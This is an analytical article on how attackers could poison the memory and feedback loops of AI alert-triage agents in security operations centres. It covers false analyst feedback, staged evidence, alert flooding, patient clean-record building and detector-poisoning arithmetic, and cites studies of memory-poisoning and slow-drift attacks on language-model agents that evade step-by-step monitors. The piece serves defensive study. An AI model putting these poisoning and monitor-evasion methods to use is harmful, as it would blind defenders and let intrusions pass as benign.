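Elastic, a security software vendor, has published the workflow of its own SOC, where every closed case can influence later verdicts even if no analyst intends it to. When a detection rule raises an alert, a query fetches the cases from the same rule that analysts closed in the last 30 days. An agent called the Pattern Finder looks for patterns in those cases, a second agent gathers fresh evidence and reaches a verdict, and a third summarises the result for the analysts. An analyst makes the final decision and must choose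 a closure reason, which joins the history that the agents see the next time the rule fires.

Elastic's prompt tells the Pattern Finder to treat the analyst's closure reason and written notes as "the truth". The agent also receives the comments on each case, the earlier AI verdict and its stated confidence. It reports what percentage of the last 50 cases were false positives or benign. Analysts can mark a verdict as wrong and explain why, but they don't have to, because the software can compare the AI's verdict with the closure reason.

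Elastic reports that its agents' accuracy rose from 60% to 92% after it gave them past closures, each rule's written investigation guide, and personnel data about the user. Because it added these together, the figure doesn't show how much the closures helped. As in Saju and Azim's test, accuracy here means agreement with the analysts' own verdicts, so an agent can score well by repeating the usual answer. Elastic gives the example of a rule that fired 50 times with 48 false positives. An agent that called all 50 alerts false positives would be 96% accurate but would miss the two that weren't.

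A click can also serve as feedback. Elastic has added a "Close Case: AI Correct" button to its Slack alerts. It assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes, tags the case and closes it, which creates a record that later agents will read. When Microsoft's agent for triaging insider-risk alerts in Purview, its data-protection product, became generally available in late 2025, analysts could report a wrongly categorised alert, but the report went to Microsoft and didn't enter the agent's memory. Such reports therefore can't correct the customer's agent or plant a false belief in it.

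Neither Microsoft nor Elastic reports testing its design with deliberately false feedback, so readers can only infer from the published steps how well each would resist it.

### When the attacker gives the feedback

Attackers were corrupting feedback before security agents existed. *In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting gmail users* (Bursztein, 2016) explains that Gmail used people's reports of what was and wasn't spam to build better filters. Spammers can have Gmail accounts too, and *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes advanced spammer groups reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to shift what the filter treated as normal mail. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein doesn't say whether any worked.

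He recommends three defences. Google's engineers can limit how much of the training data any small group of users supplies, compare a newly trained filter with the old one on the same traffic, and refuse to launch a filter that fails on a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages.

These defences suit a filter that learns from millions of people, where an attacker must submit a lot of false feedback to change the results. A SOC may have only ten people teaching its agent, and a single false lesson may be enough for an attacker. Limiting each person's share would mostly discard honest feedback. Testing against a fixed set of known attacks would catch a lesson broad enough to clear old phishing emails, but not one that clears a single new domain, since no verdict in the set would change. Comparing verdicts on recent mail with and without the lesson would work better, because it would show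 which emails the lesson affects. Microsoft's preview displays a lesson's wording but, as far as the documentation shows, not its effect on past emails.

An attacker would need to be an analyst, or have an analyst's account, to do in a SOC what the spammers did in Gmail. With Microsoft's agent, an attacker with this access could send the company an email, report it from a mailbox they control, wait for the agent to flag it, and correct the verdict to false positive, giving a specific reason that fits the email. If the evaluation rejected the feedback, they could reword it and try again, as Microsoft advises honest analysts to do. The checks catch careless feedback, but an attacker can use rejections to improve false feedback.

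A thief with this access could also close the alerts about their own intrusion. Planting a false lesson is worth the extra work because the lesson stays in effect after the company resets the stolen password. The feedback page records who submitted each lesson, when, and the reason they gave. This would deter an insider more than a thief, whose lessons are recorded under someone else's name.

In Elastic's workflow, the same thief could close cases with false reasons and notes, and the effect would depend on how often the rule fires. If a rule has produced 50 closed cases in the last month, one false closure barely changes the percentage. If it has produced none, the thief's closure is the only past case, and the Pattern Finder will report that 100% of past cases were benign. The thief's notes could have more influence than the percentage, since the prompt presents them as true regardless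 of how many other cases there are. After the company recovers the account, the false closures stay in the lookup until they are 30 days old, unless someone corrects or removes them.

An attacker may also want the agent to raise too many alarms. Bursztein describes 4chan users trying to sink CNN's app in 2017 by leaving thousands of one-star ratings. The equivalent in a SOC would be teaching the agent that a partner's emails are phishing. Microsoft warns that even honest feedback can cause too many alarms, and gives the example "Mass internal emails with attachments are phishing." A lesson like this would mostly waste analysts' time, since they still check suspected phishing themselves.

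### When the analyst is honest and the evidence is staged

An outsider without an account can try to get a real analyst to teach the agent something false. They could register a domain that looks like a supplier's and send an ordinary payment reminder with no malicious link, worded urgently enough that someone reports it and the agent classifies it as phishing. The analyst checks the email, finds nothing harmful and changes the verdict to false positive. That correction is right for this email, but the analyst makes a mistake if they go on to teach the agent that payment reminders from this domain are legitimate.

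This lesson would pass Microsoft's checks because the feedback concerns the email under review and probably nobody has given feedback about the domain before. Microsoft also tells analysts to be specific and include details such as the sender and subject. These details make lessons more precise, but the attacker chose them and can repeat them in the malicious email. Staged evidence can convince even a careful analyst, though a tired one is easier to mislead.

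The preview helps here if the analyst uses it to check how far the lesson goes beyond the evidence. An analyst who has checked that an email contained nothing harmful would still need the purchasing department or an existing contract to confirm that the domain belongs to a supplier. The benefits-provider lesson was sound because the analyst knew about the switch from a source other than the email.

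An attacker can corrupt the alert history in Elastic's workflow even if the analyst never generalises wrongly. The attacker does something odd but harmless that triggers a rule, the analyst correctly closes the case as benign, and for 30 days the closure appears in the history of every alert from that rule. Because the lookup matches on the rule, the history for an alert about a server can include a harmless case from a laptop. The Pattern Finder compares users, hosts and addresses across the cases and may detect the difference, but it still reports one percentage for the whole rule.

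Elastic has stronger protection at the next step. The investigating agent's main instructions come from a guide written by the company's detection engineers. The agent also runs its own queries and must state whether the new alert matches or contradicts the historical pattern. A staged case doesn't change the guide or the fresh evidence. If the guide tells the agent to check a user's recent logins, it should do so even when the last ten cases were harmless. It is unknown how often the agent overrules a history that suggests an alert is harmless.

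According to Elastic, the Pattern Finder has no tools, so injected content can't trick it into running a query or sending data anywhere. Elastic also says this ensures that injected content can't override the agent's behaviour, which is too strong a claim because the agent still reads the current event and old case comments, and these may contain text an attacker chose. Planted text misled Pandey and Bhujang's model even though it had no tools either. If the Pattern Finder were misled, its conclusions would go straight to the investigating agent, which does have tools.

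### When the agent's own verdict comes back

In Microsoft's design, lessons come only from feedback that an analyst chooses to teach, so an alert that the agent closes by itself doesn't produce one. But the agent writes the lesson's final wording, and a hurried analyst might approve a paraphrase that goes further than they intended. The feedback page keeps the analyst's original reason beside the lesson, so a later reviewer can compare the two.

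The agent's closures could still mislead another system that learns from closed cases, or a model trained on them. Microsoft's agent tags the incidents it handles and assigns the alerts to its own identity. Microsoft recommends creating a dedicated agent identity, but customers may instead connect an existing user account. If they do, and the other system reads only the verdict and the account name, the agent's verdict will look like a person's. Microsoft suggests using an account that serves only the agent, with a display name that makes this obvious.

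Elastic's one-click button is more of a worry, because it records the AI's verdict as an analyst's closure. Suppose the agents wrongly call some activity benign on 1 March, and an analyst agrees with a click. When the rule fires again on 20 March, the lookup returns the first case, under the analyst's name and with notes that software filled in. The agents treat it as a confirmed precedent and call the activity benign again, and the analyst clicks again. The first case drops out of the lookup at the end of March, but the second remains until 19 April. Because the 30-day limit applies to each case separately, the mistake can last as long as the rule keeps firing and analysts keep clicking. This can happen without an attacker, though an attacker would benefit from it.

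The same habit would inflate the accuracy figure. Let $a$ be the share of AI verdicts that are really correct, and $c$ the share of wrong verdicts that analysts catch. If analysts never overrule a correct verdict, the measured agreement is

$$A = 1 - (1 - a)\,c$$

With $A$ = 92%, true accuracy is 92% if analysts catch every error and 84% if they catch half. It could have stayed at 60% only if analysts caught just one wrong verdict in five, which seems unlikely, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. The earlier 60% is more trustworthy because Elastic says its analysts were ignoring the AI summaries then, and so judged the cases themselves. Elastic added the button after making the changes that raised accuracy, but analysts could already read the AI's verdict before choosing a closure reason.

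Elastic could check this by having analysts close a random sample of cases without seeing the verdict, and comparing the results. It could also pass the button's tag to the Pattern Finder, so that the agent could distinguish one-click approvals from closures where an analyst wrote the reasons. The fields Elastic lists in the agent's prompt don't include tags.

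## Can flooding a team with alerts produce false "benign" verdicts?

An attacker can flood a team with alerts by repeatedly triggering a detection rule with harmless activity that resembles the attack they are planning. Analysts close these alerts as benign, and the closures join the case memory that the agent consults when the rule fires again. One staged case barely changes the record of a rule that fires often, but hundreds might. By the time of the real attack, nearly every similar case in memory is harmless, which could lead the agent to judge the attack benign. If the flood also wears the analysts out, they may start closing alerts without reading them, and a real attack could then enter the memory as benign too.

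Something similar can happen by accident. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) quotes a SOC manager whose customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also the database command for deleting a table of data, so every sale raised an alert for SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a website's input. The manager said the team couldn't turn the rule off, even though it was poor.

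Suppose a security agent triaged this shop's alerts. An outsider could search the site for drop tables a few hundred times from rented computers, let the team close the alerts, and then try a real injection. Because the searches were harmless, the analysts would have closed those alerts correctly, so checking their work for abnormal error rates would not reveal the attack.

The attack depends on which verdict the analysts record. Flooding a company with failed break-ins would work badly where the team has a separate closure code for failed attacks, as in Saju and Azim's system, because past closures would then show that the rule catches attackers. The attack also requires an agent that consults past closures. The research system *CORTEX*, which splits triage among several agents, carried nothing over from one alert to the next in its experiments, so earlier closures could not have influenced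 its verdicts.

### How closely people look at each alert

Yang, Chen and colleagues estimated in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (USENIX Security, 2024) that only 0.01% of alerts come from true attacks. They analysed 115.6 million network alerts from the nine-member SOC of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The SOC received an average of 134,738 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and 24,965 a day between December 2020 and July 2022.

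In the later period, software automatically blocked the source of some alerts, which left about 13,764 a day for people to handle. At one minute each, these would take 229 hours. Nine people working eight hours every day could review less than a third of them, so they probably could not have read most of these alerts individually.

The 0.01% is 1,114 alerts out of 14.4 million in the later period. They came from three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of them. Without that one, about one alert in a million would have come from a real attack. The share is therefore an unreliable estimate for other SOCs, but an analyst who expects the next alert to be harmless will nearly always be right.

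Yang and colleagues attributed 27% of the alerts to failed attacks and 49% to benign triggers. They couldn't explain the remaining 24%, even with help from two of the SOC's analysts. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up without documenting it. A team that keeps tracing suspicious alerts to colleagues has good reason to accept innocent explanations.

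The centre also had a harmless flood of 2.7 million alerts, set off by outside security firms it had hired to test its defences. Of these, 92% concerned a recently disclosed flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. An intruder exploiting that flaw in early 2022 could have hidden among roughly 2.5 million harmless alerts. Yang and colleagues could identify the testers by their known addresses, but a percentage for the whole rule would not have distinguished the testers' alerts from an intruder's.

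Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The "99% false positives" in their title is one lead analyst's estimate, and they found that most of these false positives were benign triggers. One survey respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200. They warn that large numbers of alarms make people less responsive, and they note that some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close.

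Pressure can also lead analysts to escalate too many alarms. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks told the researchers that they do this because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines. A flood aimed at such a team might produce many escalations and few hurried closures. The paper also recommends feeding analysts' verdicts on false alarms back into detection models, so that the models learn which correct detections don't matter to that organisation. This would reduce repeat alarms, but a flood could exploit this process.

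Neither study measured how often overloaded analysts close a real attack. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) simulated how analysts respond to a detection model's confidence scores, using fixed rules in place of people. One rule assumed that analysts escalate only when the model's confidence that an alert is an attack is at least 70%. The simulation shows the consequences such behaviour would have, and Chowdhury and Tanvir leave a test with real analysts for later work.

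### A model of the overloaded analyst

Huang and Zhu (2021) had already modelled deliberate flooding in *RADAMS*, calling it an informational denial-of-service attack. Their attacker has broken into an industrial control system and mixes real attacks with feints, which are attacks meant only to raise alerts. In one example, the attacker repeatedly enters wrong passwords for a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor.

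The model assumes that an operator's efficiency at time $t$, written $\omega^t$, lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how many new alerts have arrived since the current inspection began. A few new alerts leave the operator alert and efficient, but beyond some threshold each further alert makes them slower. An inspection that runs from $t_1$ to $t_2$ therefore contains an effective inspection time of

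$$\tilde{\omega}^{t_1,t_2} = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} \omega^t \, dt$$

The operator can reach a verdict only if the time spent on an alert, multiplied by their efficiency, exceeds the time the alert needs. Suppose an alert needs ten minutes of full attention and the flood has halved the operator's efficiency. If a new alert pulls them away after 12 minutes, they have done only six minutes of useful work and the inspection is incomplete.

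Huang and Zhu's defence makes some of the alerts that arrive during an inspection less noticeable, for example by removing their sound. It learns how many to mute from the operators' responses. In simulations, this cut the risk from flooding by up to 20%, but a muted alert might be the real attack.

Huang and Zhu's model assumes "prudent" operators, who put any alert they can't resolve into a queue for later. In this model, a flood delays the response to a real attack, which may be all the attacker wants, but it doesn't produce a false "benign" verdict. For a flood to produce one, overloaded analysts would have to guess, as they might when their managers count closed tickets. Feints can build up a misleading history even when analysts close them correctly.

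An attacker can easily trigger false alerts. Huang and Zhu cite earlier tools that triggered false alarms in Snort, a common network-monitoring program, by sending traffic that matched its detection patterns.

### What 450 harmless alerts do to the odds

Suppose the furniture shop's rule fired 50 times last month, and analysts closed 48 of the alerts as false positives and confirmed two as real attacks. The record is then 96% benign. If an attacker triggers 450 more alerts with harmless searches, 498 of the 500 alerts are benign, or 99.6%, even though the number of real attacks hasn't changed.

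An agent that uses this share as its starting belief should update it with Bayes' rule. Let $A$ mean that the new alert is an attack, $B$ that it is benign, and $E$ the evidence the agent finds:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears in attacks divided by how often it appears in harmless activity. The flood changes the starting odds of an attack from 2 to 48 (1 to 24) to 2 to 498 (1 to 249).

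For the shop, strong evidence might be an unusually large reply from the website, which could mean it sent out the whole customer list. If such a reply follows half of real attacks and one in 1,000 harmless searches, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500.

| Evidence in the new alert | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack, before the flood | Chance of attack, after the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
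| Nothing that favours either side | 1 | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Weak signs of an attack | 10 | 29% | 3.9% |
| The unusually large reply | 500 | 95% | 67% |

Whether the agent should escalate also depends on the cost of each mistake. Chowdhury and Tanvir use a standard threshold:

$$t^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

Here $C_{FP}$ is the loss from a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the loss from a missed attack. If a missed attack is ten times as bad, the agent should escalate whenever the chance of an attack is at least 1/11, or 9.1%. The weak signs meet this threshold only before the flood, while the large reply meets it both before and after. The flood raises the likelihood ratio needed for escalation from 2.4 to 24.9.

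If a missed attack were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating would fall to about 1%. Before the flood, the agent would escalate every alert from this rule based on its starting estimate alone. Afterwards, it would close any alert without further evidence of an attack.

The error is in the starting odds, not in Bayes' rule. Those odds should reflect how likely the next alert is to be an attack, but the 450 extra alerts reflect only how many searches the attacker chose to send. If the agent recognised the extra alerts as one campaign and counted them as a single case, the record would be 49 benign out of 51, or 96.1%, almost the same as before. Recognising the campaign could be hard if the alerts came from hundreds of addresses.

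The agent's better protection is that a real attack usually has to do something the harmless searches did not, such as make the database return its contents. The attacker can send any number of harmless searches, but can't remove that difference without abandoning the attack. This protects the agent only if it can see the difference. If the shop's logs record the search but not the size of the reply, the likelihood ratio stays near 1 and the agent's verdict depends on the history.

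A short history is easier to flood. In Elastic's workflow, for example, the agent gets a percentage for only the last 50 cases, so 50 harmless alerts would push out any real attacks and make the record 100% benign. An agent that took this literally would start with zero odds of an attack, and no evidence could raise them. In practice, a language model may not do this calculation, and could give the figure more or less weight than Bayes' rule would.

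### Demanding more evidence before dismissing an alert

Security agents can miss attacks for lack of evidence even when nobody has tampered with their history. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026) introduced ALERT-BENCH, which gives a security agent one alert at a time and requires it to search recorded logs before dismissing or escalating the alert. The researchers used 1,247 alerts from a four-day recording, including 225 from attacks. They tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

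The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. ReAct, a method in which each search result guides the next step, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, but only 30.3% when at least one returned records. Across the five methods, agents that found no records dismissed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attacks, so 82% of these dismissals were correct. In this test, 18% of the alerts came from attacks. Attacks are far rarer in a real SOC, so dismissing alerts after empty searches would appear correct almost every time.

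Asking an agent to review its own verdicts made them less accurate. One method corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones, and another corrected 25 but introduced 132.

The researchers then built AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third decides or requests more evidence. AIDA needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. It can dismiss one only with positive evidence that the activity is harmless or after an investigation thorough enough to justify closing it. If a search finds nothing and doesn't settle the matter, AIDA records the result as a gap.

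On the same alerts, AIDA missed seven of 225 attacks (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods, but only about 12 of its 230 escalations were harmless. It averaged 4.79 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. In a second recording of 337 alerts, it missed one of the 20 attack alerts.

The drop in missed attacks seems to come mainly from how the evidence-gathering agent investigates, and the debate between agents probably explains little of it. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the evidence-gathering agent caught 92.6% of the attacks by itself, the same share as the full system. In the main test, the deciding agent overturned 31 verdicts, all of them proposals to escalate harmless alerts. The gain also depends on the model, since AIDA running on the small Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9.3% of the attacks.

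ALERT-BENCH doesn't test flooding. The agents had no record of past closures, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules that raised no harmless alerts, whereas in a flood the harmless alerts come from the same rule as the attack. The closest cases are three attack alerts whose log lines were identical to harmless ones except for details such as the time. AIDA dismissed all three. That is too few to give a rate, but it fits the arithmetic, because evidence can't separate cases that look identical in the logs.

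AIDA's stricter rule for dismissing alerts could help against flooding if the agent has to base each dismissal on what happened in the new case. If a record of 498 harmless closures counted as positive evidence, the flood itself would satisfy the rule. Ignoring history isn't enough either if the system treats alerts with too little evidence as needing no action, as *CORTEX* does with those it files as "undetermined".

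Unlike a tired analyst, an agent can give the 450th alert as much attention as the first. At AIDA's cost of about $0.11 per alert, investigating the whole flood would cost about $49.

### Would anyone notice the flood?

Hundreds of extra alerts can attract the attention that an attacker wants to avoid. Yang and colleagues describe an intruder who broke into a server through a database account with no password. The server then raised 1,100 alerts in under four hours, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine over four hours. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off, though this took about three and a half hours from the first alert.

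A patient attacker could spread 450 alerts over a month, which is 15 a day, or about 0.1% of the alerts this SOC had left after automatic blocking. Yang and colleagues compared the noisy server with a limit of three standard deviations above the average, which works out to about 38 alerts per machine in four hours. An attacker who stayed just below that limit could send 450 alerts to one machine in two days. The flood would be much easier to spot in a count of alerts per rule, because the furniture shop's rule would go from 50 alerts a month to 500.

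The monitoring tool in that SOC also merged repeated scans from one source into a single alert, so an attacker scanning 200 machines from one address might add only one case to the history. The attacker would need many addresses to get around this. Using many addresses wouldn't look odd by itself, because the SOC blocked attacks from 721,169 addresses in the later period, and about 75% of attacking addresses were active for only one day.

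An attacker could also wait for a surge that already has an explanation, such as the Log4j scanning. A team that notices a flood may still make things worse by closing all the alerts in bulk, unless it keeps them out of the history the agent consults.

These studies include no confirmed case of someone flooding a SOC with alerts to mislead a learning system. Yang and colleagues trace the alert surges they explain to a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), Log4j scanning and the centre's own logging systems. The Gmail spammers did try to corrupt a learning system through volume, but they supplied the verdicts themselves.

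In the 2013 breach of the retailer Target, a detection tool caught the malware and one SOC passed the alarm to another, which ignored it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the second SOC may have been sceptical of the alarm, but they do not claim that the attackers caused this scepticism.

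## Can an attacker build a harmless record before attacking?

An attacker can keep the activity of a single account, machine, domain or file harmless for weeks, until security tools treat it as familiar, and then use it to attack. Unlike a flood of alerts, which changes what an agent expects from everything that triggers the same rule, this takes few alerts, so a count of alerts per rule would look normal.

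A harmless record can help an attacker in two ways. Many detection tools learn what is normal for an account or a machine and alert on departures from it, so the record can stop an alert from firing. If an alert fires anyway, a security agent may look up how earlier cases about the same account ended and lean towards the same verdict.

### How an account's past enters a verdict

Torq's *Recall Brings Implicit Learning to the SOC* describes a commercial product that does this lookup. When an alert arrives, Recall searches closed cases for the same IP address, file hash (a fingerprint computed from a file's contents), web address, host name or email address. It ranks the matches by how much they overlap with the new alert, how distinctive the shared items are and how recent the cases are. It then reads each case's final verdict and the analyst's notes. In the vendor's example, a login from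 a suspicious address looks risky, but in past cases the same user on the same machine often raised this alert after travelling or using a VPN, and the team judged it harmless each time.

Recall accepts only exact matches because two file hashes that differ by one character can belong to unrelated files. Exact matching also avoids the confusion between similar addresses that affects searches by meaning. It weakens a flood sent from hundreds of rented computers, since those cases set no precedent for a new address, although they may still match on the name of the targeted server. It does not hinder an attacker who keeps using one account or domain, because every past case matches exactly.

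According to Torq, a match on a rare file hash or an unusual email address counts as strong precedent, while a match on a common Windows program or a shared company address counts as weak. This weighting makes sense when the records are honest, but a domain that an attacker registers for one operation is rare by design, so a few harmless cases involving it would look like strong evidence that it is safe.

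Recall also checks for unreliable history. If analysts closed half of the matching cases as false positives and escalated the rest, it lowers its confidence and recommends further investigation. It responds similarly when a verdict contradicts the notes beside it. Torq's *Ground Truth* (2026), a white paper on the wider platform, lists the same checks. These checks look for contradictions, which a patient attacker's record would not contain.

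Torq's list also covers a new low-severity alert whose matching past cases were critical attacks. Recall flags the mismatch so that the new alert isn't escalated just because the old ones were. The dangerous case is the reverse, where a serious alert follows a string of minor, harmless cases. The same comparison might catch it, but Torq doesn't list this case and reports no test against a deliberately staged record.

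### How much a clean record proves

A clean record is good evidence of honesty only if a hostile account would have trouble producing one. Suppose that a share $q$ of hostile accounts stay clean on purpose, and that each of the others does something visibly bad on any given day with probability $p$. The chance that a hostile account shows $k$ clean days is then

$$P(k \text{ clean days} \mid \text{hostile}) = q + (1 - q)(1 - p)^k$$

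If honest accounts always look clean, this is also the factor by which the record should multiply the odds that the account is hostile. Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 5% and $q$ is 10%. After 90 clean days the factor is about 0.11, so the odds should fall roughly ninefold. Ignoring patient attackers would mean setting $q$ to zero, which would cut the odds about a hundredfold. With $q$ at 10%, the factor hardly changes after 90 days because it is already close to its minimum, $q$.

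Nobody knows $q$ for real attackers, and it can change. If SOCs start to give long records more weight, attackers will gain more by waiting, and more of them will do it.

### Shifting what a detector learns as normal

Well before language-model agents existed, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, poisoned a detector that monitors traffic across a large network. The detector learns the main patterns in how traffic on different links rises and falls together, and flags traffic that doesn't fit them. An attacker who plans to flood a target can send smaller amounts of traffic along the same route beforehand, so that the detector learns to treat it as normal.

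In the team's tests the year before, the detector missed 4% of attacks after training on clean data. Adding an average of 10% more traffic to the links along the attacker's route raised the miss rate to 24%. A slower version, called Boiling Frog, raised the volume by 5% each week, and after three weeks the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection.

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how many harmless-looking events such an attack takes against a simpler detector. This detector turns each event into a point in space, for instance with one coordinate for the size of a web request and others for the characters it contains. It accepts a new point within a fixed radius $r$ of the centre, which is the average of the stored points, and updates the centre after every accepted point.

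The attacker wants the detector to accept an attack that lies outside the radius. The best move is to send a point just inside the boundary, in the direction of the attack. The detector accepts the point, the centre moves slightly towards it, and the boundary moves too. The attacker then repeats this from the new boundary. After $i$ such points, the centre has moved by

$$D_i = \frac{(\mathbf{c}_i - \mathbf{c}_0) \cdot \mathbf{a}}{r}$$

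where $\mathbf{c}_0$ is the original centre, $\mathbf{c}_i$ the current one and $\mathbf{a}$ the direction of the attack. $D_i$ = 1 means that the centre has moved by one radius.

Each attack point lies one radius from the current centre, so it moves the average by $r$ divided by the number of stored points. If the detector starts with $n$ points and keeps everything, that number keeps growing and each step is smaller than the last. The steps add up to

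$$D_i = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

so the attacker needs at least $n(e^{D} - 1)$ points to move the centre by $D$ radii. The effort grows exponentially with the distance. If the detector holds only $n$ points at a time, every step moves the centre by $r/n$, which gives $D_i = i/n$, and the attacker needs just $nD$ points.

Kloft and Laskov prove that last formula for a detector that makes room by removing an average point. They argue that the same pessimistic result holds for a sliding window, which drops the oldest point. Working through the sliding window shows that it is worse for the defender. The oldest points lie around the original centre, so dropping them takes away what was holding the centre back. For the first $n$ attack points this gives, on average,

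$$D_i = \left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)^i - 1$$

and the attacker needs about $n \ln(1 + D)$ points. Later the attacker's own points start to drop out, and the centre settles to a steady pace of about two radii per $n$ points. The table applies these results to a detector that starts with 1,000 points.

| How far the centre must move | Unlimited history | Fixed size, average point removed | Sliding window, oldest point removed |
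|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 | about 1,670 |

Keeping unlimited history helps a lot against an attack that looks very different from normal activity, but hardly at all against one that looks similar. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 classes of attack on web servers, using real web requests recorded at a German research institute. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. In one test, the detector held 250 requests, and the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of them.

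### Who else contributes to the record

The strongest protection in this analysis comes from other people's traffic. If the attacker supplies only a share $\nu$ of the points, the honest points keep pulling the centre back, and on average it can never move further than

$$D \le \frac{\nu}{1 - \nu}$$

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.05 radii, even with unlimited time. For the 20 web attacks, the attacker would have needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of all traffic. Kloft and Laskov checked the highest figure by simulation, and the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. They note that this much traffic would be expensive to generate on a busy website.

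That protection largely disappears when the record belongs to a single account or domain. An attacker who registers a domain sends all of its traffic, so $\nu$ is 1 and the formula sets no limit. With a stolen account, the limit depends on how much of the activity is still the owner's. The centre can move by at most one radius if the owner does half of the activity, and by at most four if the attacker does 80%. A dormant account gives no protection. A detector that pools many accounts is harder to shift, but it captures less about each one.

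Kloft and Laskov's other safeguard has the same weakness. They suggest switching off learning and restoring an earlier, safe state when false alarms pass a threshold, such as the 0.5% used in their tests. Those false alarms come from honest points that fall outside the boundary as it moves towards the attack, so a domain with no honest traffic would never raise them.

Language-model agents seem to benefit from honest history in a similar way. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about health records and found that poisoning worked far less well when the agents already had legitimate memories. An agent would have such memories of a supplier's domain it has handled for three years, but not of a domain it first saw last month.

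### What forgetting does to the record

A detector that discards old data also discards old poison. Suppose an attacker moves the detector's centre by one radius and then stops, and the detector accepts the next 1,000 honest events. A sliding window of 1,000 points now holds only honest events, and its centre is back where it began. A detector with unlimited history still holds all 1,718 attack points, and its centre has moved only about a quarter of the way back.

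The table shows that the sliding window, which drops an old record after 1,000 events, is also easier to poison. An attacker can move its centre by a full radius with 693 events, compared with 1,718 for the detector that keeps everything. However, the detector with unlimited history adapts slowly when people's work really changes.

Case memory involves the same trade-off. Recall gives recent cases more weight, though Torq says that older ones still count when their evidence is strong. Torq doesn't publish the rate. If a case's weight halved every 30 days, a harmless case closed today would count 16 times as much as an attack confirmed 120 days ago. A simple fix would be to let harmless cases lose weight faster than confirmed attacks, but old attacks would then count against accounts for longer, even after the team had cleaned them up.

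### Checks that see one step at a time

Suppose a detector compares each night's upload from a server with the average of the previous 30 nights and alerts if the new figure is more than double. An attacker who controls the server raises the upload by 5% a night. No alert fires, because each upload is at most about 1.95 times the recent average. After 60 nights the upload has grown from 200 MB to 3.7 GB. A detector that also compared each night with the month before the increase began would have alerted on night 15, but it would also have alerted on any server whose legitimate traffic had more than doubled over the years.

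A study by Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague found a similar weakness in tests of language-model agents with memory. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, the colleague describes 2,614 simulated attack sequences of four types, which the researchers call chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. They tracked each agent over several interactions instead of recording only whether the attack succeeded. Slow drift and backdoor triggering could pass checks that judged each step separately, and became visible only in later interactions.

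Some attacks also looked riskier at one stage and less risky at the next before they took effect, so a monitor that waits for risk to rise steadily could stop tracking an attack too early. The researchers recommend testing agents over whole sequences of interactions.

*ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a Russian news report, supports the general point about step-by-step checks, but it gives no success rates and doesn't mention security agents, so it doesn't show how often a SOC's agent would fail. According to the report, the study appeared in IEEE Access, and its simulated attacks can't show how common such attacks are in practice.

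The separate pieces may also be harmless on their own. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting drift in agents' memory, cites an attack called MemCollusion that combines innocuous fragments into something harmful. Drift can also happen without an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose ordinary memories from earlier tasks change their behaviour on later, unrelated ones. A team that finds its agent has become more lenient towards an account would therefore still have to work out whether an attacker caused the change.

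### What the attacker has to put up with

An attacker who builds a record has to keep control of the account or domain the whole time. A domain has to be paid for while the attacker waits. With a stolen account, every harmless login is another chance to get caught. In the VPN example, an analyst might ask the user whether they had been travelling. If each staged alert had a 5% chance of exposing the attacker, ten alerts would have about a 40% chance.

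An attacker can avoid building a record by stealing an account that already has a long, honest one. The agent then trusts the account because of what its owner did. Torq warns that context goes stale as ownership changes, and its platform records both when a fact was true and when the system learned it. That could help with a domain that has changed hands, if someone records the sale, but not with a stolen password, because nobody records the theft.

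The attack must also be similar enough to the harmless record. Twenty quiet VPN logins, for example, do little to make it look normal when an account copies the customer database. In the geometric model, the attack has to fall inside the boundary when it arrives. Kloft and Laskov's attacks started close to the boundary partly because the researchers had made them resemble ordinary web requests in everything except the malicious part. They also deliberately made the cautious assumption that the attacker knows the detector and its data exactly, while real attackers would usually have to guess.

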